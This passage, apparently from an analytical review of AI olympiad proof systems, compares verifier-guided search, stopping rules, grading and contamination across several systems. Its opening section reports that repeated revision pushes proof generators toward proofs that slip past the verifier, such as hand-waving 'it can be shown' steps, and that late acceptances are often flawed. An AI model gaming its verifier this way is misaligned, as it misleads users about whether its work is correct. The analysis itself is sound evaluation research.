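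Revision adds to the pressure toward proofs that the verifier accepts, whether or not they are correct. If a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 is criticized for testing only ten cases, the generator can supply the missing argument or write "it can be shown that the pattern continues", and either may satisfy the verifier. After several rounds, the highest-ranked proofs are those whose remaining faults the verifier doesn't notice. Unlike a habit learned in training, such a trick doesn't carry over to the next problem unless someone trains the generator on the results.

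NVIDIA's development tests contain some evidence of this. Moshkov and colleagues ran each checkpoint alone, and then the full system, on the same 30 problems. For each round, they report how many problems had an accepted proof and how many points a jury of outside models gave those proofs. Combining the four runs gives these averages, which Moshkov and colleagues don't calculate:

| Round in which the system first accepted a proof | Accepted proofs | Average jury score (out of 7) |
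|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 6.9 |
| 2–5 | 49 | 6.7 |
| 6–8 | 8 | 4.9 |

In three of the four runs, the last accepted proof was badly flawed, scoring 3, 1 and 0. The proof that scored 0 came from the full system in round 6 and contained the invalid column-swapping argument.

Eight late proofs are too few for a precise estimate, and the runs use the same problems. The problems remaining by round 6 are also the hardest, so sound proofs would be rarer even if revision had not trained the generator to hide errors. Both explanations are reasons to trust a late acceptance less than an early one.

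### What each stopping rule guards against

The three systems stop under different conditions. The following table gives the chance that a single proof gets full marks in every check, if the checks are independent:

| Type of proof | 4 checks (MaxProof) | 16 checks (NVIDIA) | 64 checks (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw that a check catches 20% of the time | 41% | 3% | under 0.0001% |
| Flaw that a check catches 5% of the time | 81% | 44% | 4% |
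| Flaw that no check catches | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sound, with a 1% chance of a false objection per check | 96% | 85% | 53% |

DeepSeek's rule is the strongest against flaws that the verifier sometimes notices. It also rejects many sound proofs, but the search can try hundreds of others. It can't catch flaws that the verifier never notices, and the verifier is the same model that wrote the proof.

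NVIDIA's 16 checks come from two differently trained specialists, so a flaw goes undetected only if both miss it. In the team's audit, this lowered false accepts to about 1%, although the specialists still miss some of the same flaws.

MaxProof checks each proof only four times but stops only after a second proof gets a perfect score. MiniMax reasons that the verifier is less likely to wrongly accept two independent proofs than one. Suppose the generator can't solve the problem and each flawed proof has a 2% chance of a perfect score. Among the first 32 proofs, the chance of at least one perfect score is 48%, and the chance of at least two is 13%. By the end of a full search, with 112 proofs, those chances rise to 90% and 66%, so the rule delays a false stop more often than it prevents one.

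The two perfect proofs may not be independent either. Both can come from revising the same flawed proof, and MiniMax doesn't require them to use different arguments. Waiting for the second also takes time. On Problem 3 of the 2025 Olympiad, the pool had a full-mark proof after one round of revision, but the search continued until round 9.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judges with shared blind spots can make wrong answers more likely to pass. That can happen with majority voting, but not when every judge must approve, because an added judge can then only cause more rejections. The paper also recommends measuring a verifier's error rates again whenever the generator changes, which is sensible for all three systems.

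### More attempts or another model?

Moshkov and colleagues tested whether sampling more proofs from one checkpoint works better than adding a second checkpoint. They compared pools of first-round proofs for the 30 development problems. The reinforcement-learning specialist judged every pool, and the outside jury then scored the top-ranked proof for each problem, with a maximum total of 210 points.

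| Proofs per problem | Tokens | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 from the reinforcement-learning specialist | 0.76 billion | 13 | 135 |
| 256 from the same specialist | 1.59 billion | 14 | 139 |
| 128 from that specialist and 64 from the imitation specialist | 1.55 billion | 15 | 159 |
| 128 from each specialist | 2.36 billion | 18 | 159 |
| 128 from each specialist and 128 from the general model | 2.67 billion | 18 | 158 |

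Doubling the first specialist's attempts added four points. Spending about the same number of tokens on the other specialist added 24, even though that specialist was weaker on its own in this test.

The two specialists solved partly different sets of problems. With 128 proofs from each, the judge accepted proofs from both on six problems, from only the reinforcement-learning specialist on seven, and from only the imitation specialist on five. Doubling the reinforcement-learning specialist's attempts produced an accepted proof for just one of those last five. More samples from one model mostly repeat approaches it already tends to try.

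Adding a different checkpoint doesn't always help. The general model's proofs solved no new problems and lowered the score by a point, because the larger pool changed which proof ranked first. Moshkov and colleagues still kept the model as a source of variety for later revisions.

Sharing ideas between proofs helped less than sampling from different models. When Moshkov and colleagues added lessons from other attempts to the revision prompt, much as MaxProof does, the search found accepted proofs for 42 of 51 problems after ten rounds, compared with 44 without the lessons. Combining four different proofs into one, as QED-Nano's search does, solved 22 of 47 problems after one round, the same as revising the four proofs separately.

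### When the best proof is in the pool but isn't chosen

A search can find a good proof and still submit a worse one. On Problem 2 of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, MaxProof's best proof scored 2 out of 7 through seven rounds of revision, until a rewrite in round 8 scored 6. The tournament then chose a proof worth 2, losing four points. This was the only one of 12 contest problems on which the tournament passed over a better proof.

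MiniMax says that the model preferred the weaker proof's style, and that comparisons are unreliable when the verifier's scores are close together. But the two proofs' scores, 6 and 2, are not close. If the verifier assigned those scores, submitting the highest-scoring proof would have avoided the mistake. If the verifier scored the two proofs alike, the problem began before the tournament. MiniMax doesn't say who assigned the scores of 6 and 2, so we can't tell which failure occurred.

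*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* found that comparing proofs directly and also judging each one separately worked better than either method alone. MaxProof combines the two methods as well, but once a proof is among the top four, a large lead in its score no longer counts.

NVIDIA's final step scores each finalist separately, without comparing them. It can choose only among the finalists, so if the search accepted only one proof and it is flawed, the 48 new scores can't bring back a better one from the pool.

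The search can also miss a solution by discarding an early attempt that would have led to it. Moshkov and colleagues tried screening first-round proofs with three checks each instead of as many as 64, and revising only the best 32. They tested this on problems for which the full search had accepted a proof in a later round. In 44% of cases, the quick screen discarded the early attempt that had led to the accepted proof. Human experts graded the accepted proofs in 14 of those cases and found 13 fully correct.

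MaxProof may run a similar risk, because it revises only four proofs per round after four checks of each. But it keeps the others in the pool, so a proof passed over in one round can still be picked in a later one.

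## What the results show about each part

DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal level in 2025, and in 2026 several systems that lacked some of its parts did the same. Shao and colleagues had mathematical experts grade the best proof from each search. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), worth 35 of 42 points. It scored 73.8% at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with four complete solutions and just under half marks on a fifth problem. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it solved 11 of 12 problems and made minor errors in the other, scoring 118 out of 120 points, compared with 90 for the best human.

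DeepSeek's experts graded its model's proofs for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind. The model scored 99.0% on the 30 Basic problems and 61.9% on the 30 Advanced ones, which go up to the hardest IMO level. The version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that won gold in 2025 scored 89.0% and 65.7%, but DeepSeek's experts didn't grade its proofs, so small differences between the two models' scores mean little. DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs.

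The later systems had several kinds of grader:

| System | Test | Score with search | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 with MaxProof | IMO 2025 | 35/42 | MiniMax, with an expert review |
| M3 with MaxProof | USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) 2026 | 36/42 | MiniMax, with an expert review |
| SU-01 | IMO 2025 | 35/42 | Human experts |
| SU-01 | USAMO 2026 | 35/42 | Human experts |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | IMO 2025 | 35/42 | A human expert, but a language model for Problem 2 |
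| QED-Nano | IMO-ProofBench | 56.9% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | IMO 2026 | 30/42 | Official IMO graders |

Nemotron-Cascade 2 is a separate NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained it for mathematics, programming and other tasks, and used DeepSeek's search method for proofs.

### Four identical scores

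DeepSeekMath-V2, M3, SU-01 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 all scored 35 at IMO 2025, solving every problem except Problem 6. These results therefore can't be used to rank the models or their training methods.

The gold line that year was also 35, and official graders did not score any of the four systems. At IMO 2026, where the gold line was 29, model judges overrated NVIDIA's system by about two points. Human experts should be less prone to overrating than models, but if they overrated any of the four by even one point, that system fell short of gold.

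Nemotron-Cascade 2's score is the least secure. An IMO gold medallist on its team graded five of the problems. A language model with a reference solution and a marking scheme graded Problem 2, because the proof was a long coordinate calculation that a person would have struggled to check in full. On the same problem, Gemini 3 Pro gave QED-Nano's coordinate proof 7 points and a human evaluator gave it 0. Nemotron-Cascade 2's proof may well be correct, but without the 7 points for Problem 2, its total would be 28.

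The USAMO results have a wider margin for error. SU-01 scored 35 and M3 scored 36, while the gold line was 25. The highest score among 340 human competitors was 35.

### Re-grading DeepSeek's proofs

Yang and colleagues also re-graded DeepSeekMath-V2's published proofs for IMO-ProofBench, using DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to grade each proof 64 times. The overall score was 78.6%, close to the 80.2% that DeepSeek's experts gave.

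That agreement is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the scoring rule after comparing scores with the human grades. Averaging the 64 grades gave DeepSeekMath-V2 73.8% on the Advanced problems, 11.9 points above the experts' figure. They therefore changed the rule so that a proof gets 0 if any of the 64 grades is 0, and the average otherwise. This lowered the Advanced score to 57.7%, 4.2 points below the experts'.

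The 16.1-point drop on the Advanced problems means that the rule set at least five proofs to 0, since each proof is worth at most 3.3 points on a set of 30. Each of those proofs received at least one grade of 0 and substantial credit in other gradings. On the Basic problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 99.5% under the new rule, which would have been impossible if the judge had given a 0 in any of its roughly 1,900 gradings. The zeros on Advanced problems are therefore unlikely to be random noise, although they could be false objections that hard proofs tend to attract.

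Under the same judge and rule, Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 53.4% on the Advanced problems, 4.3 points below DeepSeekMath-V2. However, Nemotron-Cascade 2 had been trained to imitate proofs written by the judge model. If both models miss the same errors, the real difference could be larger.

### The top of the benchmark

Newer systems have passed DeepSeekMath-V2 on IMO-ProofBench. When Yang and colleagues checked the benchmark's expert-graded leaderboard in March 2026, the highest score on the Advanced problems was 91.9%, achieved by Aletheia, a Google research agent that uses Gemini Deep Think to write, check and revise proofs. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 76.7%.

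In June 2026, MiniMax reported that GPT-5.5 scored 90.85% on the whole benchmark without any search. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.71%, M3 67.40% and Claude Opus 4.7 65.85%. The judge was GPT-5.4, which is from the same family as GPT-5.5. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 80.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.6%. The two scores for GPT-5.5 differ by ten points, which is more than the gap between many of the systems on the benchmark. Both sets of results date from the first half of 2026, and newer models may have done better.

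We can infer little about DeepSeek's method from these scores. Qu and colleagues point out that the companies behind the leading proprietary systems have mostly not disclosed how those systems were trained. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the training used a meta-verifier or a reward for accurate self-assessment.

### Which system used which part

Published descriptions make the comparison possible for six systems. In this table, "no" means that the description doesn't include the part.

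| System | Verifier trained on proofs | Meta-verifier | Self-assessment reward | Automatic labels for retraining the verifier | Use of DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Yes, for the reward and the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its own |
| M3 with MaxProof | Yes, but only for the search | No | No | No, outside judges labelled its data | None reported |
| SU-01 | Yes, DeepSeekMath-V2 for the reward | Only in the judge's own training | No | No | Examples and judge |
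| QED-Nano | No, a general model with marking schemes | No | No | No | About 7,500 proofs to imitate |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | Yes, for the search | Only as examples to imitate | No, its weight was 0 | No | Examples and choice of problems |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Learned to verify from examples | No | No | No | 816,000 examples |

Four systems reached a gold-medal score without all of DeepSeek's parts, so a laboratory doesn't need to build every part to reach that score. But three of the four relied on DeepSeekMath-V2 or on Speciale, which DeepSeek had trained with the same data and reward. If meta-verification made DeepSeek's critiques more accurate, those three could have gained some of the benefit without training a meta-verifier themselves.

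M3 is the best counterexample because MiniMax doesn't report using any DeepSeek model. Its result shows that a panel of outside judges can also provide a strict enough reward, at least for problems that somebody has already solved.

Huang and Yang reached gold level without training a verifier. But Google may have trained the model they used, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on proofs in ways it hasn't described, so even this result doesn't show what a model can do without such training.

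### What each part adds

The direct way to measure what a part contributes is to train the system again without it, but Shao and colleagues report no such run for DeepSeekMath-V2. The rise in critique quality from 0.85 to 0.96 concerns the verifier and doesn't measure how much the generator's proofs improved. They also don't report the generator's scores after each round of training, which would have been a simple way to show whether retraining the verifier on automatic labels kept helping.

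There is better evidence for using a proof verifier as the reward. Li and colleagues tested SU-01 on IMO-ProofBench after each stage of its training:

| Stage | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| After imitating worked examples | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| After reinforcement learning with DeepSeekMath-V2 as judge | 77.1% | 38.1% |
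| With search | 91.0% | 49.5% |

The training stage that used DeepSeekMath-V2 as judge added almost nothing to SU-01's score on the Basic problems but added 12.9 points on the Advanced ones, equivalent to about four complete proofs. Over the same stage, its accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a benchmark of olympiad problems with final answers, rose only from 77.2% to 77.5%. This is what we would expect if training with the verifier improved the model's ability to write complete arguments, not just to find answers.

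But the stage also introduced repair tasks and the reuse of rare successes, and any further training might have helped. The answer-based stage before it added 19.1 points on Basic and 10.4 on Advanced, so rewarding final answers improved SU-01's proofs too. The model had already learned by imitation to write and check proofs, which may be why rewarding only final answers didn't undo that training.

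In QED-Nano, the gain from reinforcement learning with a model judge depended on the benchmark. Imitating DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs raised the model's IMO-ProofBench score from 20.4% to 39.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 40.0%. On ProofBench, a different set of problems, imitation raised the score from 19.5% to 33.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 44.9%, a gain nearly as large as the one from imitation.

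Moshkov and colleagues also compared models on their 30 development problems, using a jury of outside models as graders. With a full search, the general Nemotron model scored 162 of 210 points, the version trained by imitation 165, the version trained by reinforcement learning 180, and all three together 188. Each model also verified its own proofs, so the 18-point gain from reinforcement learning could come from better writing, better checking or both. Still, the general model earned 77% of the points before NVIDIA gave it this specialised training.

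There is no comparable test of the self-assessment reward, the meta-verifier or the automatic labels, because no other system in the table used any of them the way DeepSeek did.

A proper test would train the full system and three others, each lacking one part, for the same number of steps. Outside graders would then mark single attempts at problems that no model had seen. NVIDIA's new benchmark of 200 unpublished problems would have been suitable before its release. Each version would need more than one run, since variation between runs can hide small effects. Qu and colleagues report a spread of 5.9 points over three runs around QED-Nano's score with search, and a meta-verifier could be well worth including even if it added less than that.

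### How much comes from the search

Search explains a large part of every contest score for which a comparison exists:

| System | Test | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | IMO 2025 | 27/42 | 35/42 |
| M3 | USAMO 2026 | 26/42 | 36/42 |
| SU-01 | IMO 2025 | 21/42 | 35/42 |
| SU-01 | USAMO 2026 | 15/42 | 35/42 |
| SU-01 | IMO-ProofBench | 57.6% | 70.2% |
| QED-Nano | IMO-ProofBench | 40.0% | 56.9% |

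SU-01's contest gains from search are somewhat uncertain, because an automatic grader scored the single attempts and people scored the results of the search. But the 20-point gain at the USAMO is too large for grading differences to explain. Without search, SU-01 would have won bronze in both contests.

Shao and colleagues don't report single-attempt scores for DeepSeekMath-V2 on any of its contests. The closest figure is 57.9% on IMO-ProofBench, which Qu and colleagues list without naming a search method. DeepSeek's own evaluation, which used search, gave 80.2%. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs for the lower figure. A person who checked Gemini's grades of QED-Nano's proofs found them slightly generous, if anything, so unusually harsh grading probably doesn't explain the difference.

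DeepSeek's search also helps models that lack DeepSeek's special training. It raised QED-Nano's score on IMO-ProofBench from 40.0% to 54.0%, using 17 times as many tokens. Nemotron-Cascade 2's score on the Advanced problems rose from 40.7% after one round to 53.4% after five. A more ordinarily trained model using the same search would therefore probably have achieved some of DeepSeekMath-V2's success.

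Search still needs verification to choose which proofs to keep. MiniMax published the best score in the pool after each round, which helps separate the gains from selecting good proofs from the gains from revising them. At the USAMO, the best of M3's first 32 proofs for each problem added up to 36 points, the same as its final score. The search's ten-point gain over a single attempt therefore came from selection, and revision added nothing to the total, though a note on Problem 6 slightly contradicts this by crediting revision with that solution. At IMO 2025, the best first proofs added up to 24 points, and revision raised the total to 35.

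In the IMO figures, however, a single attempt scored 27, three points more than the best of 32 attempts. The two numbers must come from different samples or different graders, so they are not a reliable guide to exactly how much of the improvement comes from picking and how much from revising.

### Had the models seen the problems?

A model trained on a solution can reproduce it without being good at proofs. This is a greater risk for DeepSeekMath-V2 than for most models. Its training problems came from a contest website, and Shao and colleagues describe no step that removed the test problems. The China and Putnam contests both date from 2024, about a year before DeepSeekMath-V2 appeared. Its base model could also have been trained on solutions from the web.

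The scores don't seem to come from simple recall. DeepSeekMath-V2 did worse at the 2024 China Olympiad than at IMO 2025, although solutions to the Chinese problems had been available for longer. It also failed Problem 6 at IMO 2025, which a model reproducing published solutions should have solved. This evidence is weak, because contests differ in difficulty and a model might reproduce an easy proof more reliably than a hard one. Exposure to published solutions could have inflated the near-perfect Putnam score more easily than the other results.

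Other teams tried to keep test problems out of their training data. MiniMax removed IMO 2025, USAMO 2026 and the IMO benchmarks from M3's proof training, along with near-duplicates. Qu and colleagues excluded every problem from 2025 competitions and searched for close matches to their two proof benchmarks. These filters clean only the data a team adds, so they can't undo the base model's earlier exposure to the problems or exposure passed on through a teacher model's examples.

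A contest held after training is the best safeguard against memorisation, which is another reason to give NVIDIA's 30 points at IMO 2026 more weight than the higher scores on older contests. Prior exposure is also unlikely to explain SU-01's result at USAMO 2026, because its starting model, the DeepSeek model it imitated and the DeepSeek model that judged it all date from 2025, before anyone had seen those problems. Li and colleagues also filtered the problems they added. SU-01 scored 35 at USAMO 2026, the same as on the older IMO, so a recipe that uses DeepSeekMath-V2 as its judge can evidently produce proofs that its models could not have memorised.
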